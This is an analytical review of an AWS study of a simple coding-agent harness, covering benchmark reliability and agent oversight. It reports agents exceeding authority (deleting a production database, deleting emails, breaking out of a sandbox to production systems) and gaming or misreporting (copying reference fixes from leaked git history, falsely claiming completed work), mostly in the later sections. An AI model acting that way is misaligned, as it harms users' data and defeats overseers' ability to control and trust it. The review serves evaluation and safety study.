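Backtracking rates were much lower on the harder benchmarks, at most 5.9% on SWE-Bench-Pro and between 0.2% and 2.0% on Deep-SWE. These lower rates don't show that agents are steadier on hard tasks, because the rate also depends on how many edits a fix takes. Many fixes in SWE-Bench-Verified are only a few lines long, so a single edit can create or destroy the whole fix. If an agent writes such a fix, removes it and puts it back, one of its three movements is backtracking, a rate of 33%. If a fix takes 40 edits and the agent also makes just one reversal, undoing an edit and then redoing it, one of its 42 movements is backtracking, a rate of 2.4%.

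The paper's data fit this explanation. Complete reversals, in which the distance rises by almost 1, occur on SWE-Bench-Verified but not on SWE-Bench-Pro, where fixes are longer and more spread out.

Different prompts can't explain the whole drop. Both Gemini models had the same prompt on SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, and their rates still fell by more than 80%. The prompt may have contributed to the drop for Opus 4.6, since it included the reasoning nudge only on SWE-Bench-Verified. An agent told to keep using tools has more chances to reopen a finished fix. Running Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Verified with the plainer prompt would show how much this mattered.

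The June version describes such patterns as stable across benchmarks, but that claim is too strong for backtracking. Opus 4.6's backtracking rate went from one of the higher ones to the second lowest of 23 models, and Grok 4.2's went from below both Gemini models' rates to well above them.

### Testing habits and timing

The labels on tool calls also show what agents do between edits. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Opus 4.6 wrote and ran small throwaway tests from the beginning, did most of its editing around the middle, and then relied heavily on the project's own test suite. GPT-5.4 increased its throwaway testing more gradually and used the project's tests less. The GPT-5 models generally spent most of their rounds writing and checking the fix, while the Gemini and Qwen3-Coder models divided their time more evenly among exploring the code, locating the fault, writing the fix and checking it.

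These patterns may not reflect the models' personalities, because here too the prompts differed. Opus 4.6 tested early on a benchmark where its prompt included an instruction to write its own tests before attempting the problem. GPT-5.4's prompt instead contained a warning about hidden tests and an instruction to verify its changes thoroughly.

Both models spent a smaller share of their activity on testing on SWE-Bench-Pro, which Gupta and colleagues find surprising because the tasks are harder. GPT-5.4 had the same prompt on both benchmarks, so a change of wording can't explain its smaller share. A more likely explanation is that longer fixes need more edits. If an agent runs ten tests but makes twenty edits instead of five, it does the same amount of testing, but testing falls from two thirds of these actions to one third.

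The researchers record when a model's average distance in successful runs first drops to 0.1 or below. In the June figures for SWE-Bench-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that point earliest, 46% of the way through, and Grok 4.2 reached it latest, at 90%. Sonnet 4.5 was also the earliest on SWE-Bench-Pro, at 53%. On Deep-SWE, every model reached it late, between 74% and 95%, because agents have to build each fix from many edits.

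An early arrival doesn't necessarily mean that the agent found the fix quickly, because arrival is measured as a percentage of the whole run. For example, two agents might both complete a fix in round 20. If one submits in round 25 and the other keeps testing until round 50, their fixes arrive at 80% and 40%. The second agent looks twice as fast only because it spent longer checking its fix.

The timing figures also complicate the paper's account of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gupta's team write that it approaches the solution more slowly than Opus 4.6. In the June figures, its average distance does reach 0.1 later, at 84% of the run against 74% for Opus. But averaged over the entire run, Gemini was closer to a correct fix, with a distance of 0.43 against 0.59. This could happen if Gemini found most of the fix early in many runs, then undid it in some of them. The split into best-so-far distance and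 backtracking is the right way to check this.

### What solution distance misses

The measure compares the text of changes rather than what they do. In the Astropy bug, the correct line copies in a block of values called `right`. An agent that wrote `right.copy()` instead would also have fixed the bug, but if no known fix contained that wording, only the deleted line would match, and the distance would be 0.5. A change that doesn't work can also match perfectly, because the formula ignores indentation and a wrongly indented line of Python can break the program. The formula also counts identical changes to the same file only once, so an agent that needs to add the same line in three places gets full credit after the first.

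The distance doesn't increase when an agent makes unwanted edits. An agent could reproduce a fix in full, damage an unrelated part of the program and still have a distance of 0, although the benchmark's tests may catch the damage. This limits the measure's use for studying agents that go beyond their instructions, because it ignores harmful extra work as well as harmless comments. The distance also doesn't show whether an agent worked out a fix or copied it from the repository's history.

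Hard tasks have fewer known fixes to compare with. For the 169 SWE-Bench-Pro tasks that none of the original models solved, the only known fix is the benchmark's own. An agent making good progress toward a different fix could stay near a distance of 1 throughout. On easier tasks, a hundred earlier attempts may have succeeded, and at least one of them probably took the same route.

The replay software also misses some edits because it can't fully interpret unusual shell commands, such as a Python script that rewrites a source file. In a successful run, the distance still ends at 0, but the distances measured before that may be wrong. A model that often edits files this way could appear to find its fixes later than it did.

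A more basic problem in measuring how agents stray is that the paper's summary tables cover only successful runs, so every backtracking rate in them describes agents that recovered. The Gemini 3 Flash run that lost the fix to django-14140 failed, so it isn't included in that model's 16.9%.

If two models each solve 80 of 100 tasks and their successful runs look alike, both models would have the same backtracking rate in the tables. This would be true even if the first never came close to solving the other 20 tasks, while the second found a correct fix for each and then ruined it. The finding that backtracking is unrelated to pass@1 has the same weakness, because it leaves out the runs in which backtracking did the most harm.

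Gupta and colleagues plot the average distance of failed runs. For Opus 4.6, it levels off well above 0, which suggests that many of its failures ended far from any known fix. But the average can't distinguish agents that never got close to a fix from agents that reached one and then moved away. The split would distinguish them, but the researchers plot the backtracking part only for successful runs.

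The researchers could test this more directly, without solution distance, by reconstructing the code as it stood after each edit in the failed runs and running the benchmark's hidden tests on every version. The share of failed runs in which some earlier version passed would show how often agents had a working solution and then gave it up.

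## What the benchmark results show and how far they can be trusted

SSA matched the published score in 44 of 66 comparisons and exceeded it in 17. Each comparison covered one model on one benchmark. Gupta and colleagues gave every model five attempts at each task and compared its pass@1 with the score its developer had published. For six of the 17 Deep-SWE comparisons, they instead used Datacurve's scores, which came from the open-source harness mini-swe-agent.

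The benchmark results are good evidence that a simple loop with one model can do about as well as the set-ups behind published scores, but much weaker evidence that SSA does better. Most of SSA's leads on SWE-Bench-Pro disappear when agents can no longer look up the answers, and faster servers could explain some of its leads on Terminal-Bench-2.

### What counts as a match

AWS calculated a 95% confidence interval around each of SSA's scores and counted a match if the published score fell inside it. A published score below the interval meant that SSA had exceeded it, and one above the interval meant that SSA had fallen short. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 72.1% of its Terminal-Bench-2 runs, with an interval from 68.0% to 76.3%. Google's published score of 68.5% is just inside that interval, so it counts as a match.

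The rule allows larger gaps on benchmarks with few tasks, where the intervals are wide. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scored 2.8 points below its published figure on SWE-Bench-Pro and 2.7 points below it on Terminal-Bench-2. AWS counts the SWE-Bench-Pro result as a miss because the margin of error is 1.6 points, and the Terminal-Bench-2 result as a match because the margin is 4.6 points.

Comparing the averages directly shows a smaller advantage for SSA, which scored higher than the published result in 35 of the 66 comparisons, lower in 30 and the same in one. AWS was strict in one respect, counting any run that ended because of a server fault as a failure.

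Matching a score also doesn't show which of SSA's features produced it, because AWS didn't test them one at a time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the gap between documented and reproduced performance is largely due to friction in the harness, not to any fundamental limit of a simple single-agent design. The results support the claim about simple designs, because one reached most of the published scores. To show that friction explains the gap, AWS would need runs that change only one part of the harness, and the gpt-oss repair comes closest to that.

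### What the confidence intervals measure

Most of the intervals follow the standard formula for a proportion:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Here *p* is pass@1 as a fraction and *N* is the total number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro, *p* is 0.5745 and *N* is 3,655 (five attempts at each of 731 tasks), so the margin is 1.6 points.

The formula assumes that all attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one task aren't. An agent that fixes an easy bug once will probably fix it again, so a fifth attempt at that bug adds less information than an attempt at a new one. As a result, the margin is too wide for estimating how much the score would change if AWS reran the same tasks, and too narrow for estimating how much it might change on a new set of similar tasks.

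The paper's pass@2 scores make it possible to estimate by how much. If a model solves a particular task with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding in at least one of two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)². The gain from the second attempt is:

[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the variance of a single attempt at that task. Its average over all tasks is therefore pass@2 minus pass@1, which for Opus 4.6 is 0.6310 − 0.5745 = 0.0565. Using 0.0565 in place of *p*(1 − *p*) in the first formula gives a margin of 0.8 points for a repeat of the same tasks. For new tasks, the margin must also account for differences in difficulty between tasks, which raises it to about 3.2 points.

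The published scores come from the same tasks as SSA's, so the narrower margin is the relevant one for SSA's scores. Using it, SSA would fall slightly short of a few published scores that it now counts as matching. On SWE-Bench-Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.0% against a published 85.0%, and its margin would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.7. AWS also treats the published scores as exact, although they vary by chance too, which makes it too easy to conclude that SSA exceeded one. For example, GPT-6 Astra's interval on Deep-SWE begins less than 0.2 points above the published 74.1%.

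None of these margins covers an error that affects every run in the same way, such as an answer left in the container or a slow server.

### How agents can look up the fix on SWE-Bench-Pro

The public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro contain exactly this kind of error. An agent can find the reference fix in five steps:

1. Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, stores each saved version as a commit with its own identifier. The benchmark's tasks come from real commits that fixed a bug or added a feature.
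2. To set up a task, the benchmark returns a copy of the project's files to their state before the fix.
3. The later commits, including the fix, remain in the copy's hidden .git folder.
4. While exploring the code, the agent runs an ordinary history command, such as one that lists commits on every branch, and finds a later commit that mentions the bug.
5. The agent runs `git show` with that commit's identifier, which prints the fix, and copies it.

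This differs from contaminated training data because the model doesn't need to have seen the fix before.

To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues made cleaned containers with the same files and earlier history but without the later commits. They compared 17 models in both versions. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | SSA, public containers (%) | SSA, cleaned containers (%) | Published score (%) |
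|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 44.3 |

The two versions differed only in the later commits, so these drops are strong evidence that agents were using those commits. Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points, and the other 13 models changed by less than 2. According to the paper's introduction, the leak inflates scores by up to 6.9%, but Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points.

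SSA's lead over the published score disappears for all three models in the table. If AWS applied its rule to the cleaned scores where it has them, the total of 61 would fall only to 60, but the number of scores exceeded would fall from 17 to 13. Opus 4.6 would go from exceeding its published score to missing it.

That recount could be unfair to SSA, because the published scores may also come from leaking containers. If Anthropic's runs of Opus 4.6 had access to the later commits, their 53.4% should be compared with SSA's 57.45%, which is higher. If they didn't, it should be compared with SSA's 50.58%, which is lower. We can't say which comparison is right without knowing how each company set up its containers.

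Gupta and colleagues also point out that four of SSA's five misses were on this benchmark. Because the leak raises scores, it could explain those misses only if it raised the published scores more than SSA's.

#### Telling agents to read the history

AWS also told four Qwen models to run certain Git commands before editing any file, including a search across all branches, to test the effect of a prompt that draws attention to the history. In the public containers, Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.40% to 66.81%. Its score in the cleaned containers was 49.68%. A model that gained little from the leak under the normal prompt could therefore gain a lot under a different one. Two harnesses could get very different scores from the same model only because one encourages it to read the history.

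Some of that gain may be legitimate, because earlier commits can help an agent understand the code. AWS didn't run the same instructions in cleaned containers, but it did search the transcripts for direct evidence of cheating, counting successful runs in which the agent had used `git show` on the exact commit containing the fix. By this measure, it attributes 23.14 percentage points of Qwen3.6 27B's score under the special instructions to the leak.

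The same search found such runs on 4.67% of tasks for Opus 4.6 and 5.33% for GPT-5.4 under the normal prompts. These figures are minimums because an agent can also learn the fix by comparing against a later branch, or from a later commit that contains the same lines, and the search wouldn't detect either.

#### The problem may be larger for newer models

Newer models seem to use the leak more. Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, used an agent to audit SWE-Bench-Pro runs and reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. The figure isn't directly comparable with AWS's because it covers only successful runs and includes fixes found on the web, while AWS had turned off internet access. Scores dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access.

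*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a guide for teams that use Codex, reports another large drop for GLM-5.2, of 21.48 points, under rules designed to prevent such shortcuts. It also notes that copying a patch takes far fewer tokens than working one out, so the leak can make a model look more efficient as well as more capable. That matters for AWS's charts of tokens against pass@1 on SWE-Bench-Pro, which use runs from the public containers. The backtracking rates for this benchmark come from the same runs.

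AWS has no cleaned scores for the newest models it ran on SWE-Bench-Pro. In the public containers, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5%, Fable 5 scored 79.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 68.5%. The scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 count as matches. Given Jain's result for Opus 4.8, it's risky to treat any of these scores as a measure of how well the model fixes bugs by itself.

#### Who has fixed the leak

The benchmark's maintainers don't appear to have announced a fix. In October 2026, Deng and Da's page for SWE-Bench-Pro, hosted by Scale AI, which released the benchmark, mentioned neither the leak nor a cleaned version. The page's phrase "Non-Contamination by Design" refers to software licences that discourage companies from training on the code. These licences don't affect what an agent can read during a run.

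Datacurve had already found the full history in the containers in a May 2026 audit, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. About two weeks later, Amazon Science wrote in its blog post that the standard containers gave agents "no access to future revisions". The paper shows that this was wrong for SWE-Bench-Pro, but the sentence remained after Amazon edited the post to mention the paper.

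The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, made its own repairs, which it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its version gives the agent a new repository with a single commit and blocks access to GitHub, which hosts the original projects. The new repository lacks the legitimate history as well as the fix, but the original history remains in the container under a disguised name, so a thorough search could still find it. CAIS says its repairs may be incomplete and warns that the official images for Harbor, a popular program for running benchmarks, may still have the leak.

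Epoch AI avoids the same risk on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by removing all Git history later than the original bug report and blocking network access, according to its page on the benchmark.

These groups' scores don't show conclusively how good SSA is. With its repairs in place, CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 50.5% in Terminus-2. AWS's cleaned score for GPT-5.4, 56.58%, is higher than both, which favours SSA. For Opus 4.6, CAIS measured 56.7% in Terminus-2, well above AWS's cleaned score for that model, but it doesn't say clearly whether those runs included the repairs. Deng and Da list 51.9% for Opus 4.6 and 59.1% for GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent, each with a margin of about 3.6 points.

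### Broken tasks on SWE-Bench-Pro

SWE-Bench-Pro wouldn't be a reliable measure of ability even in a perfectly sealed container. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-Bench-Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench-Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by software agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, and a review by experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

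Some of these tasks have tests that reject correct work. In one, the instructions specify a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that weak tests were the most common fault in an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks.

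Frontier models now score about 80% on the public tasks, according to OpenAI. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. Models could pass others because they already know the real fix, which would reveal requirements that the instructions leave out.

Broken tasks weaken AWS's main comparison less than they weaken claims about a model's ability. SSA and the published runs used the same tests, so a bad test should usually affect both. But a score of 57% doesn't mean that a model can fix 57% of realistic bugs.

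In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should include a record of audits, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. AWS meets part of this standard. It checked for the leak and published second scores even though they reduce its apparent success. However, its headline count still uses the public containers.

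### How servers and time limits change Terminal-Bench-2 scores

Terminal-Bench-2's limits on time and computing resources stop anyone from buying a better score with more hardware, but they also make the score depend partly on the computers used to run the test. Gupta and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

- A slow model server uses up time on every round of the loop, and failed requests use up more because the harness has to repeat them.
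- Most tasks begin with the agent downloading software. If several tasks run on one machine, they share its network connection and the downloads take longer.
- A memory limit can stop a demanding job, such as training a small model, even if the agent's commands are correct.

AWS ran 13 models both with the benchmark's limits and without the limits on memory and agent time. These five show the range of results:

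| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

AWS summarizes the gains as 5–10 points. The average across all 13 models is 5.6 points, and only about half of the models' gains fall within that range. Most of the difference comes from a handful of tasks that often run out of time. AWS names five, including compiling the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor and training an image classifier. Five of the 89 tasks are worth 5.6 points, so a model that always failed them under the limits and always solved them without limits would gain the average amount from those tasks alone.

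The limits can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 scored about one point lower than Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and eight points higher without them.

The paper estimates the effects of server speed and of the number of tasks per machine at the same 5–10 points each, but gives no measurements for either. AWS identified both effects from its logs, and both could plausibly slow an agent down, but their size is uncertain.

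These effects make it harder to interpret SSA's best results. With the normal limits, SSA exceeded the published Terminal-Bench-2 scores of three Claude models by 5.6 to 8.5 points. AWS ran the Claude models at full production capacity on Bedrock, its own model-hosting service, with no more than ten tasks at once. If Anthropic's runs had slower servers or more crowded machines, part of SSA's lead could come from the infrastructure. Gemini 3 Flash's 16-point lead is probably too large for infrastructure alone to explain.

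The comparison was fair in one important respect, because AWS used SSA scores obtained under the same limits as the published ones. These were the official limits, except for the Qwen models, whose developer had removed them. Agents had internet access on this benchmark and could have searched for solutions, but Amazon Science says a manual review of the trajectories found no attempts to copy one.

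### Benchmaxing and KiroRank

Amazon Science uses the word "benchmaxing" for reporting higher benchmark numbers, and warns that such numbers may come partly from infrastructure rather than a better model or harness. Lichtenberg uses it more accusingly, to mean inflating scores through server configurations, and writes that companies routinely manipulate or ignore these configurations. AWS's experiments show that the configurations affect scores, but not that any company has manipulated them.

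A team can get a misleading score unintentionally. For example, it might reasonably remove a time limit to find out whether a model can do a task at all, and a reader might then compare the result with a score obtained under the limit. In his interview with Lichtenberg, Deoras objects to relaxed limits because companies using agents in production will have constraints of their own. The score with limits is therefore more useful to someone who needs a quick answer on modest hardware, provided their limits resemble the benchmark's.

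Lichtenberg compares benchmaxing with KiroRank, a leaderboard built by Amazon employees. Some employees had reportedly run AI agents on pointless tasks to climb it, and Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026. In both cases a number stopped measuring what people wanted to know. But the KiroRank users raised their rankings deliberately, while a slow network can change a benchmark score without anyone intending it. Deoras also distinguished benchmaxing from what happened with KiroRank.

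### AWS's commercial interest and what others can check

AWS benefits if customers believe that one harness can work well with any company's model. Its Bedrock service offers models from several developers, including the Claude and GPT-6 models in this study, so customers who can switch models without rebuilding their software can stay with AWS when they do. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, offer their own harnesses. Deoras told Lichtenberg that performance is "really not locked into any single model provider", a research conclusion that is also a selling point for AWS.

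The results support a limited version of that claim. With small changes to its prompts and tools, SSA can run models from seven families and usually get about the score each developer reports. But customers who swap models may see very different performance. In the same harness, pass@1 on Deep-SWE ranged from 44.8% for Qwen3.8 27B to 77.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the published scores came from general-purpose harnesses, so Lichtenberg oversimplifies by presenting the results as a challenge to companies whose harnesses are built for their own models. For instance, Anthropic used Terminus-2 for Sonnet 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, so SSA's result there doesn't show that it beats a harness designed for Claude.

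AWS's stake in the results is a reason to check the work, and the open code makes much of that possible. Anyone with access to the models can read the prompts and tools, repeat a run, or change one setting to see its effect. They could also run the newest models in cleaned SWE-Bench-Pro containers, or repeat a Terminal-Bench-2 run on slower servers.

Some results will be harder to check. Gupta and colleagues promise to release the code, settings, prompts and tool descriptions, but not the 154,000 trajectories, so outsiders may have to pay for new runs. The paper's settings for SWE-Bench-Pro leave out GPT-5.3, one of the models that exceeded its published score. The settings for the two older SWE benchmarks also leave out seven results that AWS added later. AWS counts six of them as matches, and the seventh, for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench-Pro, has no published score for comparison. For Sonnet 4.6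 on SWE-Bench-Verified, Amazon Science lists the effort setting as maximum, while Gupta and colleagues list it as high. The logs of the original runs would show which is correct.

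## Sandboxes, human oversight and agents that exceed their task

All of AWS's experiments ran in containers, where an agent's mistakes could damage only a copy. A company that connects an agent to its live systems loses that protection. Deoras proposes restoring it with a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems where the agent tries each action first. He told Lichtenberg that without one, an agent will either be too cautious or take very risky actions. Software teams already test new features this way before release, and he thinks agents need the same.

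Lichtenberg also asked whether the harness is where a person steps in to correct an agent. Deoras answered "yes and no". He wants the scientists who build agents to study what goes wrong after deployment, but doesn't want to overwhelm users, who would direct the work "and then take the hands off". The sandbox would therefore do much of the checking that a human reviewer might do. The AWS research doesn't test this plan, because no run led to a change in a live system.

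### One database change, from proposal to production

Here is an invented example. An online shop asks an agent to speed up its order search. From the code it has read, the agent concludes that nothing uses an old column in the orders table, called `region_old`. With a sandbox, the change could go like this:

1. The agent proposes a script that deletes the column and reorganizes the table.
2. The harness runs the script on a copy of the database. The sandbox also contains copies of the shop's programs, but no passwords for the real systems.
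3. Automated tests place an order, refund it and produce the monthly tax report. The tax report fails because it reads `region_old`.
4. The release program rejects the script, and the harness returns the error to the agent. The agent now has evidence against its assumption and writes a second script that keeps the column.
5. The second script passes. The release program, which the agent doesn't control, applies exactly that script to production and keeps a backup in case someone has to reverse the change.

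The sandbox catches the mistake because one of the tests depended on the agent's false belief about the system. It does so whether the belief came from long reasoning without tool calls or from a harness that returned incomplete search results. In this respect a sandbox is a broader remedy than AWS's reasoning nudge, which only encourages the model to look.

A sandbox can also contain the damage from a careless test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that GPT-5.6 wiped the production database of Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer. According to Lemos, the model later wrote that it had deleted the data by mistake while running tests. In a sandbox with no access to the real database, the same tests would have destroyed only a copy.

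### What a sandbox misses

A sandbox can differ from production in ways that hide problems. The shop's copy might hold 10,000 orders and the real table 40 million, so a script that takes a second in the sandbox could stop customers from ordering for twenty minutes. Another department's billing program might use `region_old`, and if the sandbox doesn't include that program, the tests won't show whether the script breaks it.

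AWS now has an emulator that imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer. Autonomous agents wrote all of the emulator's code, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). An emulator like this could form part of a sandbox, but a successful test in it is good evidence only if the real service behaves the same way.

The isolation can also be incomplete. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in which an agent responded to a simulated web error by collecting a researcher's files from the real internet. One file was a safety benchmark full of dangerous requests. The agent's OpenAI account was blocked as a result, and campus security eventually became involved. Nolan reports a more serious case, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox during an internal security test. They gained access to production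 systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Even a perfectly isolated and accurate sandbox can't show whether the user authorized an action. Suppose the shop's agent also deletes every customer account that has been inactive for five years. The search gets faster, and the tests all pass because they only check whether the shop works, not whether its owner agreed to the deletion.

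### False beliefs, exceeded authority and false reports

"Straying off task" can describe several failures that need different remedies:

| Failure | In the shop example | Would the sandbox catch it? | Another way to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a false belief | The agent deletes a column that the tax report needs | Yes, if a test uses the column | Searching all the programs for the column's name |
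| Exceeding authority | The agent deletes inactive accounts | No, because the tests still pass | A rule against deleting accounts, or a question to the owner |
| Falsely reporting completion | The agent reports that it checked the tax report, but never did | Only if the sandbox runs that check itself | Comparing the agent's report with the record of its tool calls |

The best-known recent example of a false report comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He told *Fortune* about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

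A sandbox might not have helped, because a file the agent never touched doesn't necessarily make a test fail. Counting the files it had opened would have exposed the problem, but this is only a minimum check, since an agent can open a file without examining it properly.

Russell's account is second-hand and doesn't explain why the report was wrong. The model may have generated a typical-looking report without regard to what it had done. Or the harness may have shortened the conversation and removed the record of which files were still waiting, in which case the agent also had a false belief about its own work. Nolan writes that OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in 2025, with its Codex agent sometimes falsely claiming to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

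Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that such behaviour comes largely from training. Human graders tended to prefer longer answers, so models learned to produce them. Developers then pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more, but a model pushed too far may do less than the user asked. If Singhal is right, some agents fail by doing too little, which is almost the opposite of the June warning about too much reasoning.

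### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, including office work, travel, shopping and software development. They defined each task by what they call an authorization contract:

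*A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*)

Here *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is a set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is a set of actions outside the user's authorization. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action in *O*, even if it completes the task and causes no further harm. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account exceeds its authority, even if it also finds the right fix.

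The researchers left the unauthorized actions technically possible but made sure agents could complete every task without them. They tested four models at two effort levels in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97.

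The agent took an unauthorized action in 1,209 (19.1%) of the 6,327 runs in which it completed its task. Checking only for completion would have missed these actions.

More reasoning made little difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) points out that at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer violations and Claude Sonnet 5 had more in all three harnesses. But none of the 12 comparisons between effort levels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore gives no support to the idea that longer reasoning generally makes agents more or less likely to exceed their instructions.

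An agent that uses tools frequently to check its environment can still exceed its task. In one run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 23.5% of runs with a benign pressure and 17.6% of runs with a planted malicious instruction. Filters that look for hostile instructions would therefore miss many of these cases.

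Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That claim is too strong, because they built the benchmark from situations where agents had already overstepped. The rate for everyday tasks could be much lower. It could also be higher for long jobs, since these tasks had a five-minute limit and they counted only violations they had listed in advance.

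### What agents do after an ordinary error

Jha and colleagues at Cornell University studied what happens when an agent runs into a routine obstacle. They simulated seven errors, including a missing file, a web page that doesn't exist and a site that limits requests. Nobody attacked the agents or gave them malicious instructions.

In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a simulated error (64.9%), the agent did something that the researchers rated a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety. This included looking through unrelated private files, getting around access restrictions and contacting strangers. The researchers call these failures "accidental meltdowns". They found one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones in 406 successful runs without errors, which is strong evidence that the errors triggered the behaviour.

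The 64.9% figure covers only runs with an error, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. In several scenarios the file the user wanted wasn't there, so an agent could behave well only by stopping and reporting the problem. The figure also depends on the mix of errors. In the main tests with GPT-5, missing web pages accounted for 120 of the 228 error runs in each harness. The ratings also involve some judgement. When Jha and colleagues had a second model rate a sample of 150 runs, the two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a meltdown had occurred.

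The agents' final reports to the user omitted about half of the unsafe behaviours. Some reports were also wrong about the task. One agent requested a data file that didn't exist, then tried a search-engine address that returned an ordinary web page with a success code. It mistook the page's formatting code for the data, analysed it, saved the result as a table and reported its "findings". The agent could have caught the mistake by looking at the first line of the file.

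The harness had a large effect on false reports. With GPT-5, 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims came from runs in Codex, although the four main harnesses had equal numbers of runs.

Errors made the runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer on average than other runs with an error. The researchers measured length in steps, so this links unsafe behaviour to more actions, not to more reasoning between actions. Higher thinking effort didn't reduce the number of meltdowns. Stopping long runs early could prevent some meltdowns, but in a preliminary analysis it also stopped a lot of useful work.

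This pattern differs from the one in the AWS warning. Many of these agents had an accurate error message, so they did not need to guess whether the file was available. Their mistake was to keep looking for ways around the obstacle.

### Should a person approve each action?

Users can tell an agent whether they want it to take an action, which a sandbox can't do. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that asking them helps. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs and exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort level and type of task.

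The questions may not have caused the whole difference, because an agent that asks may be more cautious in other ways. The user was a language model with a fixed policy of refusing every unauthorized action an agent proposed. A person answering such questions all day would probably be less reliable.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told *The Register* that he expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to hospital staff who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. The comparison is plausible, but Hembree gives no measurements of how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents.

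Brandwine would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it and avoid it for rapid, repeated decisions. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls, nearly all of them harmless, and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. The review takes 50 minutes. If the harness requires approval only for the three calls that delete data or send messages, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 15.

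Selective approval works only if the software enforces it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles writes that this instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed a long conversation. The agent started deleting messages, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. Her approval rule existed only as text in the conversation. If the harness had blocked every deletion she hadn't confirmed, the rule would still have applied after that text was lost.

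*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that a system outside the agent should require new permission whenever the task changes materially. In the shop example, the agent could adjust the search without interruption but would need permission before it moved on to customer accounts. This would require fewer approvals than checking every call. It is hard to decide when one task has become another, especially if each step looks like a small extension of the last.

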